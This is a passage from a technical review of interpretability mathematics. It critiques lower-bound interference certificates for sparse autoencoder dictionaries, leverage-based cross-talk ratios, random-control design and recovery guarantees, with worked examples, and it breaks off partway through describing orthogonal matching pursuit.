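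The weights also partly reflect the overlaps themselves. If the gradients pointed equally in all directions, ωᵢⱼ would be the absolute overlap of atoms i and j in the full layer, so selecting heavily weighted pairs would mean selecting overlapping ones. Even with exact Fisher weights, the sum would not bound reconstruction error, which also depends on the strengths and the decoder. Javidnia lists validation on downstream tasks as future work.

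Javidnia also lists scaling to wide dictionaries as a limitation. F has 65,536 entries for 256 atoms but 4.3 billion for 65,536 atoms. Javidnia suggests diagonal, block or low-rank versions for wide dictionaries. A diagonal version would be useless for the certificate because it sets every interaction weight to zero.

### Zero violations and the jamming index

In every run, the measured sum was at least as large as the certified minimum. Javidnia presents this as a correctness check and also lists it among the experiment's key scientific questions. It can only be a correctness check, because the theorem holds even for random atoms with random weights. A violation would mean the program had a mistake, such as a missing rescaling step, a projection onto more than r directions, or a pair in the subset with a weight below τ.

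The experiment also tests a jamming index, which Javidnia defines for each cluster as the average number of active atoms divided by the effective rank R. For a code z, the number of active atoms is (|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)² / (z₁² + … + zₘ²), which again counts large entries and nearly ignores small ones. The index is meant to measure overload, where a cluster uses many atoms at once but the loss is sensitive in only a few directions. If it does, it should be higher in clusters with more measured interference.

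In Llama at layer 16, the correlation between the index and the weighted overlap of the projected atoms was 0.63. In Qwen it was 0.03 and in Gemma −0.08. With 40 clusters, the 95% interval for Llama's correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, while the other two results are consistent with zero correlation. Llama's correlation also varied by layer, measuring 0.81 at layer 8, 0.30 at layer 12 and 0.07 at layer 24. Sorting the layer-16 activations into 256 clusters instead of 128 lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.38. Javidnia concludes that certification transfers across models but that the link between the index and interference does not.

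Even the positive correlations need careful interpretation, because both quantities depend on the effective rank R. The index has R in its denominator, and the overlaps come from atoms compressed into r dimensions, where r is R rounded up. A cluster with a small effective rank will therefore tend to score high on both, whatever the number of active atoms. Correlating the overlaps with 1/R alone would show whether the number of active atoms adds anything. Qwen and Gemma show no correlation despite this shared dependence, so the negative result is more convincing than the positive one.

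### From 512 gradients to new text

A certificate is exact for the atoms, subspace and weights used to compute it. If an analyst keeps the dictionary and the r directions but runs the model on new text of the same kind, the atoms are unchanged, so the unweighted total is still at least q²/r − q. But the weights are averages over 512 gradients, so they will change with the new text. A pair that barely cleared the threshold in the first sample may fall below it in the second.

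For independent and approximately normal samples, the standard error of a weak interaction weight is about 1/√512, or 0.044. A subset of 25 atoms has 300 pairs, and the certificate holds only if all of them are above the threshold. Dividing a 5% risk of error evenly among the pairs requires a margin of about 3.6 standard errors, or 0.16. A sample threshold of τ = 0.1 therefore guarantees nothing about the weights in the wider population of text. A sample threshold of 0.26 would support a population threshold of about 0.1, provided that the analyst chose the subset using other gradients. Choosing the subset with the same gradients favours pairs whose weights came out too high by chance. The margin must also be wider because tokens from the same passage are not independent.

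The effective rank has a bias of its own. The sum of squared eigenvalues in its denominator equals an average over all pairs of sampled gradients, and this average includes each gradient paired with itself. Those self-pairs inflate the denominator, so R comes out too low in small samples. For data with P samples of Q measured coordinates, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/R(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R(true),

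under assumptions that include samples of equal length. Here the coordinates are the atoms, and F includes all of them, so only the term for the samples matters. With 512 gradients, a true effective rank of 10 becomes 9.8, which rounds back up to 10. A true value of 100 becomes 84. For 150 atoms at τ = 0.1, that raises the bound from 7.5 to 11.8. Both numbers are valid, because each concerns a projection onto a different number of dimensions, but the larger one owes its size to the small sample. Loss gradients also vary in length, being close to zero wherever the model confidently predicts the right token, and this makes the bias worse. Chun and colleagues remove most of it by leaving out the self-pairs, and an analyst can apply their correction before rounding.

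For the five seeds in the coverage table, Javidnia kept the activations and clusters fixed and repeated only the later steps, including gradient sampling, and acknowledges that this is not a full repetition from the start. The results show that the number of positive bounds is stable when one redraws the gradients from the same 200,000 tokens, but they do not settle how the certificate behaves on new text. A test on new text would freeze the dictionary, the subspace and the subset, collect fresh gradients from other documents, and use the smallest weight found there as the new τ.

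## Why a valid bound can be far below the measured overlap

A valid certificate can be many times smaller than the overlap it bounds. The proof replaces every interaction weight in the subset with the smallest one and assumes the atoms are spread as evenly as possible. Each step lowers the total by a factor that an analyst can calculate exactly, so the slack of any certificate is the product of these two factors.

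### Splitting the slack

Let T be the total squared overlap of the q projected and rescaled atoms, summed over all ordered pairs without weights. Let S be the same sum with each term multiplied by its interaction weight ωᵢⱼ. The slack is S divided by the certificate, and it splits as

S / (τ(q²/r − q)) = (S/T)/τ × T/(q²/r − q).

S/T is an average interaction weight in which each pair counts in proportion to its squared overlap. The first factor is this average divided by the floor τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the subset contains one pair with weight 0.4 and overlap 0.8, and another with weight 0.1 and overlap 0.1. The plain average of the two weights is 0.25, but the first pair supplies almost all the squared overlap, so S/T is 0.395 and the factor is nearly 4. If heavily weighted pairs also tend to overlap more, as they would if the gradients pointed equally in all directions, the floor is a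 particularly poor substitute for the average.

The second factor depends on the eigenvalues λ of the Gram matrix. As in the proof of the Welch bound, the r eigenvalues that can differ from zero have an average of q/r, and their squares add up to T + q. The squares of any r numbers with that average add up to q²/r plus the squared distances from the average. Subtracting the q diagonal entries gives

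T = (q²/r − q) + Σ(λ − q/r)²,

where the last sum runs over r eigenvalues, counting zeros if the atoms span fewer than r dimensions. The second factor is therefore

1 + Σ(λ − q/r)² / (q²/r − q),

which equals 1 only when all r eigenvalues are the same.

For example, eight atoms in four dimensions can have eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. The bound before weighting is 64/4 − 8 = 8. The squared eigenvalues add up to 22, so the actual overlap is 22 − 8 = 14, and the factor is 14/8 = 1.75. The formula gives the same factor, because the squared distances from the average eigenvalue of 2 are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, and 1 + 6/8 = 1.75. If the average weight is four times the floor, the slack is 4 × 1.75 = 7.

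Unequal eigenvalues are likely in the Llama experiment. The variance of a cluster's activations falls from each retained direction to the next, so atoms fitted to those activations will probably align more with the first few directions.

The first factor is at most 1/τ because no interaction weight exceeds 1. The second factor is at most r(q − 1)/(q − r), which is 7 for eight atoms in four dimensions. It reaches this maximum when all the atoms lie along one line, because that makes the total T largest.

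### Small subsets and uncounted atoms

The second factor is sensitive to how far q exceeds r. If r is 10 and the eigenvalues' squared distances from their average add up to 6, the unweighted figures are as follows.

| Atoms in the subset (q) | Certified minimum | Actual total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 126 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
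| 11 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

The bound misses the same amount of overlap, 6, in every row. The factor rises because the minimum, q(q − r)/r, shrinks towards zero as q approaches r. Since q is a whole number, the factor is largest at q = r + 1, and at q = r the bound is vacuous. A large factor may therefore mean that the subset was barely big enough to certify anything, and the bound may miss little overlap.

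Slack also excludes atoms outside the subset, because the measured sum and the bound both cover only the selected ones. With 25 atoms out of 256, the certificate covers 600 of 65,280 ordered pairs, or less than 1%. It leaves out every pair with at least one atom outside the subset. In ten dimensions, the unweighted minimum is 37.5 for 25 atoms and 6,298 for all 256. The slack on the subset can therefore be 7 even when the gap between the certificate and the interference in the whole cluster is far larger.

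### Measured slack in three models

Javidnia's main runs at layer 16 give these values for the clusters with a positive bound.

| Slack | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Median | 7.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 10.9 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Largest | 48 | 57 | 19 |

The median certificate is about 14% of the measured sum in Llama, 15% in Qwen and 30% in Gemma. The loosest certificates are about 2% of the measured sum in Llama and less than that in Qwen. On Llama, the median ratio of measured sum to certificate stayed between 5.8 and 8.6 when the seed, layer, dictionary width, sparsity penalty or number of clusters changed, so this looseness is typical of the procedure on that model.

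The tables give only the product of the two factors. Neither factor can be below 1, so in Llama's tightest cluster each is at most 1.2, and the weights are therefore close to the floor and the eigenvalues nearly equal. In Llama's loosest cluster, the weights alone could explain the slack of 48 only if the floor τ were about 0.02 or lower. Otherwise, uneven eigenvalues must account for part of it. An analyst who knew which factor was larger could decide whether to work on the weights or on the arrangement of the atoms.

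The median slacks make the bounds for Llama and Qwen, the models with lower coverage, look slightly tighter than they are. The medians leave out five Llama clusters and two Qwen clusters because their bounds are vacuous and have no finite slack. Counting these clusters as infinitely loose would raise the Llama and Qwen medians a little and leave Gemma's unchanged.

### A bound that rests on a smallest eigenvalue

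The same paper has a second lower bound, on the mismatch between neighbouring clusters, that is even looser. Javidnia describes each cluster by the 32 directions along which its activations vary most. Javidnia then takes activations near the boundary between two clusters and converts their coordinates from one set of directions to the other in two ways. One uses a rotation fitted to the activations, and the other uses a rotation computed from the angles between the two sets of directions. Either rotation may include a reflection. The mismatch is the average squared distance between the two results.

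For the two rotations Q and P, the bound is the sum of the squared entries of Q − P, multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the activations' coordinates. That eigenvalue is the average squared coordinate in the direction where the activations are smallest, so the bound is computed as if the activations were this small in every direction.

Suppose activations lie in a plane, with an average squared coordinate of 1 along one axis and 0.0001 along the other. If two rotations differ by a given angle, the distance between their outputs is the same fraction of the activation's length for every activation. The mismatch is proportional to 1 + 0.0001 and the bound, with the same constant, to 2 × 0.0001, so the mismatch is about 5,000 times the bound whatever the angle.

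Across pairs of clusters, the median slack of this bound was 7.8 on Llama, 9.5 on Gemma and 11.1 on Qwen. The largest slacks were 400 on Llama, 2,074 on Gemma and 5,368,921 on Qwen. The bound still held for every pair. Javidnia notes that when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the slack mainly reflects the small constants that keep the calculation stable, so the exact size of the Qwen maximum probably means little.

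The Qwen result also explains why Javidnia prefers medians. The mean slack there is 39,653, and one of the 170 pairs accounts for about 80% of the total. The median would be the same if that pair had a slack of 100. But a median does not show how loose the bound can be for a particular pair, so anyone using individual bounds also needs the range.

The interference certificate avoids such extremes because the analyst chooses τ and can keep it high by leaving weakly connected atoms out of the subset. The analyst can control the smallest eigenvalue of the activations only by discarding directions.

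### What a loose bound can support

A positive certificate proves that the weighted overlap of the selected atoms is not zero, however large the slack. Any subset with more than r atoms must have some weighted overlap, so the certificate adds only a lower bound on the amount.

Certificates do not reliably rank clusters by their measured sums. A cluster with a certificate of 4 and a slack of 3 has a measured sum of 12, while a cluster with a certificate of 2 and a slack of 10 has a measured sum of 20, so ranking them by certificate reverses their order. Slack in the main Llama run ranged from 1.2 to 48. Even with that range known, one certificate would have to be about 40 times another to guarantee that its measured sum was also larger.

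Comparisons between layers or models have the same weakness, and they also involve subsets of different sizes in different numbers of dimensions. Gemma's lower slack means that its certificates capture more of the measured overlap, but it does not show whether Gemma has more or less interference than Llama.

A small certificate also does not show that the overlap is small, because the proof may not capture most of it. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for a different kind of certificate, which guarantees accurate linear readings when all overlaps are small. Its limits at high sparsity levels come from the method of proof and do not rule out a working linear readout.

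### Tightening the certificate

An analyst can add up the certificates of several subsets that share no atoms, since no pair is then counted twice. This recovers some of the overlap outside the first subset but requires more searching. Splitting a large subset for this purpose weakens the bound. In ten dimensions, 40 atoms have an unweighted minimum of 120, but two groups of 20 have minimums of 20 each, for a total of 40.

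The analyst can also combine nested subsets. In the previous section, 40 atoms with a floor of 0.05 gave a certified bound of 6, and 15 atoms with a floor of 0.2 gave 1.5. If the 15 are among the 40, the analyst can count the first 0.05 of every weight over the larger subset and the remaining 0.15 over the smaller one. The combined bound is 6 + 0.15 × 7.5, or about 7.1.

A more thorough fix uses a version of the Welch bound for vectors of unequal length. *Cross Frame Potential* states that if the squared lengths of some vectors in n dimensions add up to L, the sum of all their squared inner products, including each vector with itself, is at least L²/n. For example, the vectors (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have squared lengths of 1, 2 and 2, so L = 5 and the bound is 25/2 = 12.5. The actual sum is 13.

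To apply this to the certificate, give each atom a nonnegative score sᵢ such that sᵢsⱼ is never larger than the interaction weight ωᵢⱼ. Then rescale each atom so that its squared length is sᵢ. The squared inner product of two rescaled atoms is sᵢsⱼ times their original squared overlap, which is at most the term that the pair contributes to S. It follows that

S ≥ (Σsᵢ)²/r − Σsᵢ²,

with S now summed over every atom that has a score. Setting sᵢ = √τ inside a subset and zero outside it gives back Javidnia's bound.

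For some scores, the new bound is much larger than the best bound from a single subset. In one example, six atoms lie in two dimensions. Three have a score of 0.6, three have a score of 0.2, and each interaction weight is the product of the two atoms' scores. The weights are 0.36 within the first three atoms, 0.04 within the last three and 0.12 between the groups. The best single subset is the first three atoms, which gives a certified bound of 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.54. The new bound is 2.4²/2 − 1.2 = 1.68, about three times as large.

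This method requires another search, this time for good scores. Any scores that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, so a rough search is enough. But a pair with zero weight forces the score of one of its atoms to zero, and the result can no longer be described briefly in terms of q and τ. The method also doesn't account for uneven eigenvalues.

For the unweighted total, measuring just the largest eigenvalue reduces that second loss. If this eigenvalue is λ₁, the other r − 1 eigenvalues sum to q − λ₁, and their squares sum to at least (q − λ₁)²/(r − 1). In the earlier example with eight atoms in four dimensions, λ₁ is 4. The squared eigenvalues must sum to at least 16 + 16/3, so the minimum overlap rises from 8 to about 13.3. The actual overlap is 14. Measuring all four eigenvalues would give exactly 14, but that is equivalent to measuring the overlap itself.

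### Measuring the overlap directly

Reporting slack requires computing the measured sum. For 25 atoms this takes 300 inner products, which is trivial next to collecting the gradients that both the bound and the measured sum require. Because all terms in the sum are nonnegative, the measured sum for a subset is also a lower bound on the sum for the whole dictionary, and it is never smaller than the certificate for that subset. For one known dictionary, the certificate is therefore never a stronger bound than the measured sum, which the analyst already has.

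The measured sum S also depends less on any single weight, because it averages over all pairs. The certificate uses the smallest weight, so one poorly estimated pair can change it. Sampling error still inflates S slightly because the weights are absolute values. With 512 gradients, a pair whose true weight is zero would have an average estimate of about 0.035.

It is practical to measure unweighted overlap directly, even in wide dictionaries. *Cross Frame Potential* gives the sum of all squared inner products as the trace of (AAᵀ)², where A has the atoms as its columns. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, AAᵀ has about 590,000 entries, while the Gram matrix has 268 million. Squaring the entries of the smaller matrix, adding them up and subtracting 16,384 gives the exact total overlap.

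A measured mean overlap can also be used to derive upper limits, which a lower bound cannot provide. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses the mean squared overlap of an SAE's atoms to limit how many pairs can overlap strongly. This follows from Markov's inequality, which implies that if the average of some nonnegative numbers is small, only a small share of them can be large. With a mean squared overlap of 0.00124, at most 0.00124/0.3², or 1.4%, of pairs can have an absolute overlap of 0.3 or more. In a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, that is at most 226 such partners per atom on average. The paper also gives a version that weights pairs by the energy of their atoms. The limit that Miller and colleagues prove on the distortion from an intervention also depends on the actual mean overlap, so substituting a lower bound would make the limit too optimistic.

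A bound based on counting cannot detect some overlaps. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the cosines, which for unit vectors are the inner products, between 22 atoms selected from SAEs for Google's Gemini model. Each atom was the best match for at least one prefix beginning with the letter a. The median over the 231 pairs was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The Welch bound for so few atoms is zero in both dictionaries, so it could not have shown the typical overlap in the narrower dictionary or its near-absence in the wider one. However, the cosines are signed, so the median could be near zero even if some pairs had strong positive or negative overlaps.

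Direct measurement can also show which atoms overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a score called feature capacity, which for a unit-length atom is 1 divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all atoms, itself included. An atom perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If three atoms form the 120° triangle in a plane and a fourth is perpendicular to that plane, the capacities are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. The certified minimum total overlap for four atoms in three dimensions is 1.33 and the measured total is 1.5, but you can't tell from either number that one atom has no overlap.

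The lower bound is still useful as a reference point for the measured total. In the example with eight atoms in four dimensions, 8 of the 14 units of squared overlap are unavoidable for a dictionary of that size, and rearranging the atoms could remove the other 6. The factor of 1.75 therefore depends only on the dictionary. The other factor, the average weight divided by τ, depends partly on where the analyst set the floor. A slack of 7 combines the two factors, so reporting each one alongside the measured sum would show how much each contributes.

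The unweighted minimum also applies to dictionaries that nobody has measured, including future refits and those whose atoms are not public. Computing it requires only q and r. The weighted certificate does not carry over to a new dictionary, because the interaction weights change, and finding the smallest one requires the atoms and the gradients.

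## Comparing a dictionary with random controls

Random directions have a mean squared overlap close to the minimum, so a measured value near the minimum does not by itself show that training arranged the atoms efficiently. Two independent random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared overlap of 1/d, which is (m − 1)/(m − d) times the Welch minimum for the mean squared overlap of m atoms. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, that factor is 1.05.

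Borobia and colleagues measured the mean squared overlap of random dictionaries in 128 dimensions, averaging over 15 dictionaries of each size. It was 2.00 times the minimum with 256 atoms, 1.33 times with 512 and 1.07 times with 2,048. With 2,048 atoms, the ratio fell to 1.001 when they used the best unit-gain readout vectors instead of the atoms themselves. A wide random dictionary, unrelated to any model, should therefore have a ratio near 1.

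### Leverage

Random dictionaries do well because their atoms share the dimensions evenly. An atom's share is its leverage,

hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ,

where A again has the atoms as its columns and the atoms span all d dimensions. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the m leverages add up to d. An atom at right angles to all the others has a leverage of 1. If two atoms are identical and at right angles to the rest, each has a leverage of 1/2.

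Leverage determines how much cross-talk an atom's reading must contain. Let g be a readout vector for atom i with unit gain, so that ⟨g, aᵢ⟩ = 1. The squares of its readings of all m atoms add up to gᵀ(AAᵀ)g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

⟨g, aᵢ⟩² ≤ gᵀ(AAᵀ)g × hᵢ.

The left side is 1, so the squared readings add up to at least 1/hᵢ. Atom i contributes 1, which leaves at least 1/hᵢ − 1 of cross-talk. The readout vector (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ/hᵢ attains this minimum. Borobia and colleagues don't claim that the optimization is new. It goes back to work by Jack Capon in 1969.

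Adding up over all atoms and dividing by the minimum total, m(m − d)/d, gives the lowest ratio that any unit-gain linear readout of this dictionary can reach:

ratio = (1/h₁ + … + 1/h_m − m) × d/(m(m − d)).

Since the leverages have a fixed sum, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they all equal d/m. It is then m²/d, and the ratio is 1. Writing c for d/m, the excess over that smallest value is exactly

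Σ1/hᵢ − m²/d = Σ(hᵢ − c)²/(c²hᵢ).

The right side measures how unevenly the atoms share the dimensions. Each term has hᵢ in its denominator, so atoms with very low leverage raise the right side most.

For the three vectors at 120° in a plane, every leverage is 2/3. The reciprocals add up to 4.5, the least cross-talk is 1.5, and the ratio is 1. If one vector instead lies on the first axis and two lie on the second, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and their reciprocals add up to 5. The least cross-talk is then 2, so the ratio is 2/1.5, or 4/3.

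### Separating the dictionary from the readout

Measuring cross-talk with another unit-gain readout gives a higher ratio. Borobia and colleagues split this ratio into two factors. The dictionary factor is the ratio just derived, which depends only on leverage. The readout factor is the measured cross-talk divided by the least cross-talk the dictionary allows, so it equals 1 for the best readout.

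A dictionary has atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each atom is its own readout vector. The diagonal atom has a squared overlap of 1/2 with each of the others, so the total is 2 and the measured ratio is 4/3. The dictionary with two vectors on one axis has the same measured ratio when its atoms are the readout vectors, and no linear readout with unit gain can improve it. The dictionary with the diagonal atom has leverages of 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, which give a dictionary factor of 10/9 and a readout factor of 6/5. A better readout would remove the readout factor.

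Many analysts read a dictionary with its pseudoinverse, whose rows are the vectors (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ. For any dictionary, these are the best readout vectors after rescaling to unit gain, so the readout factor is always 1. A ratio computed this way therefore cannot be evidence that a network decodes its features well.

### Released dictionaries and two kinds of control

Borobia and colleagues computed the dictionary factor for 40 released matrices, after rescaling every column to length 1. According to their abstract and table of results, 24 are sparse autoencoder (SAE) decoders and 16 are MLP down-projections, although their introduction calls all 40 sparse autoencoders. The SAEs belong to the Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 families of language models. The down-projections come from another model, LFM2.5-350M, and carry the output of the neurons in each layer. Their columns are part of the model, so no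 analyst chose how many there are.

| Matrices | Number | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in the same shapes | 7 | 1.0000 | 1.0005 |
| SAEs fitted to a randomly initialized SmolLM2 | 10 | 1.0038 | 1.0065 |
| SAEs fitted to the trained SmolLM2 | 10 | 1.0105 | 1.1351 |
| All released matrices from trained models | 40 | 1.0055 | 1.2018 |

All 40 dictionaries have a higher ratio than a random matrix of the same shape. This comparison rules out the numbers of atoms and dimensions as an explanation, but not the fitting procedure, because the random matrices were not fitted to anything. Training might give an SAE uneven leverage regardless of the activations it receives.

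The research group EleutherAI fitted one SAE to each of ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and another to the same layer of a randomly initialized copy, using the same text and training recipe. In all ten layers, the SAE for the trained model has the higher ratio. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned and not from fitting an SAE.

The evidence for this is much stronger in some layers than in others. At layer 18, the trained model's SAE is 13.5% above the minimum and the random copy's is 0.6% above. At layer 3, the figures are 1.05% and 0.45%, so fitting an SAE to an untrained network produces more than 40% of the excess. The lowest ratio among the 40 matrices, 1.0055 for a late layer of Qwen3-1.7B, is within the range for the random SmolLM2, though the models and matrix shapes differ. Borobia and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison uses only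 one pair of models.

The model may also have learned something simpler than a set of features. Activations can vary much more in some directions than in others. Random directions drawn with the same unequal variances and rescaled to length 1 have uneven leverage. If the variances have effective rank R, defined as for the gradient matrix F, a wide dictionary of such directions has a ratio of roughly 1 + 2/R. At R = 20 the ratio is about 1.1, which is higher than for 17 of the 24 SAEs. The random copy of SmolLM2 does not rule out this explanation, because training can change the variances too. Borobia and colleagues could not test it because they used only decoder matrices, without activations.

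The ratio depends more on the layer than on the width. In Qwen3-8B it falls from 1.20 at layer 17 to 1.02 at layer 30, although other model families do not follow the same pattern with depth. In the three Pythia dictionaries it stays near 1.07 at every width, even though the leverages become more uneven as the dictionaries get wider, with the standard deviation rising from 28% to 47% of the mean. The ratio barely changes because it depends mainly on the lowest leverages, and most of the added spread is among the higher ones.

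### When every affine readout must fail

The ratio is an average over atoms, so it can hide a feature that is very hard to read. For individual features, Borobia and colleagues ask how many features can be active before no affine readout can reliably detect a given one. An affine readout takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Each feature is either off or active with a strength above some positive minimum, since a barely active feature is almost indistinguishable from an absent one.

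No affine readout works if a weighted average of activations with the feature on equals a weighted average of activations with it off. The readout would have to put the same point on both sides of its threshold. To find out when this happens for on-or-off features, write aᵢ as a weighted sum of the other atoms, with weights between −1 and 1. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. Then

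κᵢ = the smallest possible value of max(P, 1 + N),

or infinity if aᵢ cannot be written in this way. Some affine readout detects feature i correctly in every combination of up to k active features if and only if κᵢ is greater than k. Computing κᵢ takes one linear programme per feature, and the smallest κᵢ in a dictionary is its affine recovery frontier.

In the triangle, a₁ can be written in terms of the other two vectors only as −a₂ − a₃. This gives P = 0, N = 2 and κ₁ = 3, so an affine readout works with one or two active features and fails with three. This matches the earlier finding that three equally active features cancel out. The two identical vectors on the second axis are each 1 times the other, so κ = 1 for both and detection fails even with a single active feature. The vector on the first axis has infinite κ because the other two cannot reproduce it.

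Low leverage forces early failure. The other atoms can reproduce an atom of leverage h using weights whose squares add up to h/(1 − h). If h is at most 1/2, it follows that

κ ≤ 1 + √((m − 1)h/(1 − h)).

A dictionary can still fail early when its leverage is spread evenly across atoms. The stacked copies of one basis attain the minimum total exactly, but κ = 1 for every atom.

For the released matrices, Borobia and colleagues used this bound instead of solving the linear programmes. They proved that some feature fails once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix. For random matrices of the same shape, the bound does not prove failure until 4 to 40 more features are active. They describe a random dictionary as "still safe" at sparsities where a released one has already failed.

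The bound does not support that description, because it can prove failure but never success. For 400 atoms in 200 dimensions with perfectly even leverage, it proves failure only at 21 active features. When Borobia and colleagues solved the linear programmes for random dictionaries of that size, the frontier averaged 6.2, which means some feature typically fails at 7. The gap of 4 to 40 therefore shows that the lowest leverage in a released matrix is lower than in a random one, but not how far apart their true frontiers are.

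The 24 SAEs operate with 50 or 64 active atoms, above all their thresholds, which range from 13 to 45. Each SAE therefore has at least one atom that no affine readout can detect correctly in every possible combination of active atoms, but the combinations where detection fails may be rare or absent in real text. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether a lower threshold makes reconstruction or steering (changing activations to alter a model's behaviour) worse.

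### Training with squared and fourth-power errors

Borobia and colleagues trained small networks to see how training affects leverage. In the main runs, d neurons receive 2d inputs, most of them zero, and the network must output the ReLU of every input. They trained some networks to minimize the squared error (L²) and others to minimize the fourth power of the error (L⁴), which penalizes a few large errors far more than many small ones.

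| Neurons (d) | Ratio: L² | Ratio: L⁴ | Ratio: random | Frontier: L² | Frontier: L⁴ | Frontier: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

With L² training, at least one feature fails by the time two are active. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to the training giving some features much shorter directions than others, since a short direction is easy to reproduce from longer ones. Ratios of 18 to 32 are therefore not comparable with the 1.2 of a released dictionary, whose atoms all have length 1.

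The L⁴ networks have ratios closer to 1 than random directions do, but by less than 2%. Training has a clearer benefit for their frontiers, which are higher by 1.3 to 1.8 active features. This advantage shrinks from 1.8 at 200 neurons to 1.6 at 400. Every network trained for 50,000 steps, which may have been too few for the largest, and Borobia and colleagues could not determine whether this or a real limit explained the decline.

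Evenly distributed leverage does not mean better performance on the task either. In a separate run with 50 neurons, the L⁴ networks had a mean squared error of 0.00119, against 0.00083 for the L² networks, which were trained on that error. The L² networks also had the better readout, with cross-talk within 0.5% of the minimum their directions allowed, compared with 2.5% for L⁴. Their high cross-talk therefore came almost entirely from the directions. All these results concern one family of tasks in at most 400 dimensions, and Borobia and colleagues say the results establish a mechanism but not its size in a deployed model.

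### Javidnia's random bases

Javidnia also ran a random control, but on the measurements that compare clusters. The control keeps the activations, the clusters and the links between them, but replaces each cluster's 32 principal directions with 32 random ones at right angles to each other. Javidnia then recomputed the mismatch between neighbouring clusters and the holonomy, which is how far coordinates end up from their starting values after being converted from cluster to cluster around a loop.

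The median mismatch score rose from 0.21 with the fitted directions to 0.64 with random ones, and the mean holonomy rose from 0.55 to 1.00. On these scales, two unrelated random rotations would have a mismatch of about 0.71, and a random rotation would have a holonomy of about 1. The fitted directions therefore line up across clusters in a way that random directions do not.

Javidnia did not rerun the interference certificate under this control, so its 85–100% coverage in the main runs on three models has no random baseline. Rerunning it with random directions would not provide one, because the bound is the same for any r directions.

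A useful control would replace the fitted atoms with random ones and keep the same gradients. Concentrated gradients favour a positive certificate whatever the atoms are, so random atoms would probably receive one in many of the same clusters. It is still unknown whether fitted atoms have larger certificates or larger measured sums than random ones, but testing this would take little extra computation.

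### Choosing a control

A random control needs the same m and d as the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary with 4d atoms has an overlap of 1.30 times the minimum when its atoms are used as the readout vectors. That looks poor compared with 1.07 for a random dictionary with 16d atoms, but it is slightly better than 1.33 for a random dictionary with 4d atoms. The dictionary and its control also both need atoms of length 1, because shortening a few atoms changes the leverages without changing any atom's direction.

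The Welch minimum does not depend on sparsity, but a frontier can only be interpreted alongside the number of features in use. An SAE trained to use 32 atoms at a time may also learn different directions from one trained to use 64, so any fitted control should have the same sparsity target as the SAE.

If the claim is about what a model learned, the control also needs the same fitting procedure, applied to a model that has not learned it. There are several ways to make such a model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used four controls for the Pythia models:

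- new random weights throughout, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept;
- the weights from before training began;
- the trained model, with random noise in place of the word embeddings.

The choice of control affects the result. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 atoms at random from each SAE, had a language model write an explanation of each one, and tested how well the explanation identified the tokens that activate it. SAEs fitted to the three kinds of random network often scored about as well as those fitted to the trained model, while the noise control scored near chance. A dictionary that beats only the noise control may therefore reflect regularities in the text that even an untrained network preserves. The size of the random weights matters too, since on several measures the networks with matched variances resembled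 the trained model more closely than the network with its original starting weights did.

Another option is to keep the trained model and randomize part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the atoms or the encoder at random values, or kept the atoms close to their random starting directions, and trained the rest. They used the same starting values, data order and training settings as for the ordinary SAEs. These controls scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for predicting a known concept from a few atoms, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

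Korznikov and colleagues drew their random directions either uniformly or with the covariance of real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. Computing leverage for the covariance-matched directions would show how much of a released dictionary's excess comes from unequal variance alone and requires no SAE training.

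## Recovery guarantees from coherence and restricted isometry

Random controls show whether a dictionary's atoms overlap more than expected by chance, but a decoder can sometimes recover the right code even when atoms overlap a great deal. Compressed sensing gives two conditions that guarantee recovery. The coherence condition depends only on μ, the largest absolute overlap between two atoms, which a computer can find in seconds. Restricted isometry depends on every group of k atoms and can allow many more active atoms, but checking it is computationally hard. Both conditions assume that the decoder knows the dictionary and that k of its atoms produced the activation.

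### The coherence guarantee

If μ < 1/(2k − 1), basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) exactly recover every code with at most k active atoms, whatever their strengths and signs. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp (2004) derived this threshold for both algorithms from a single condition.

Basis pursuit considers every code that rebuilds the activation exactly and returns the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. This is a linear programming problem. OMP picks atoms one at a time:

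1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and pick the atom with the largest absolute value.
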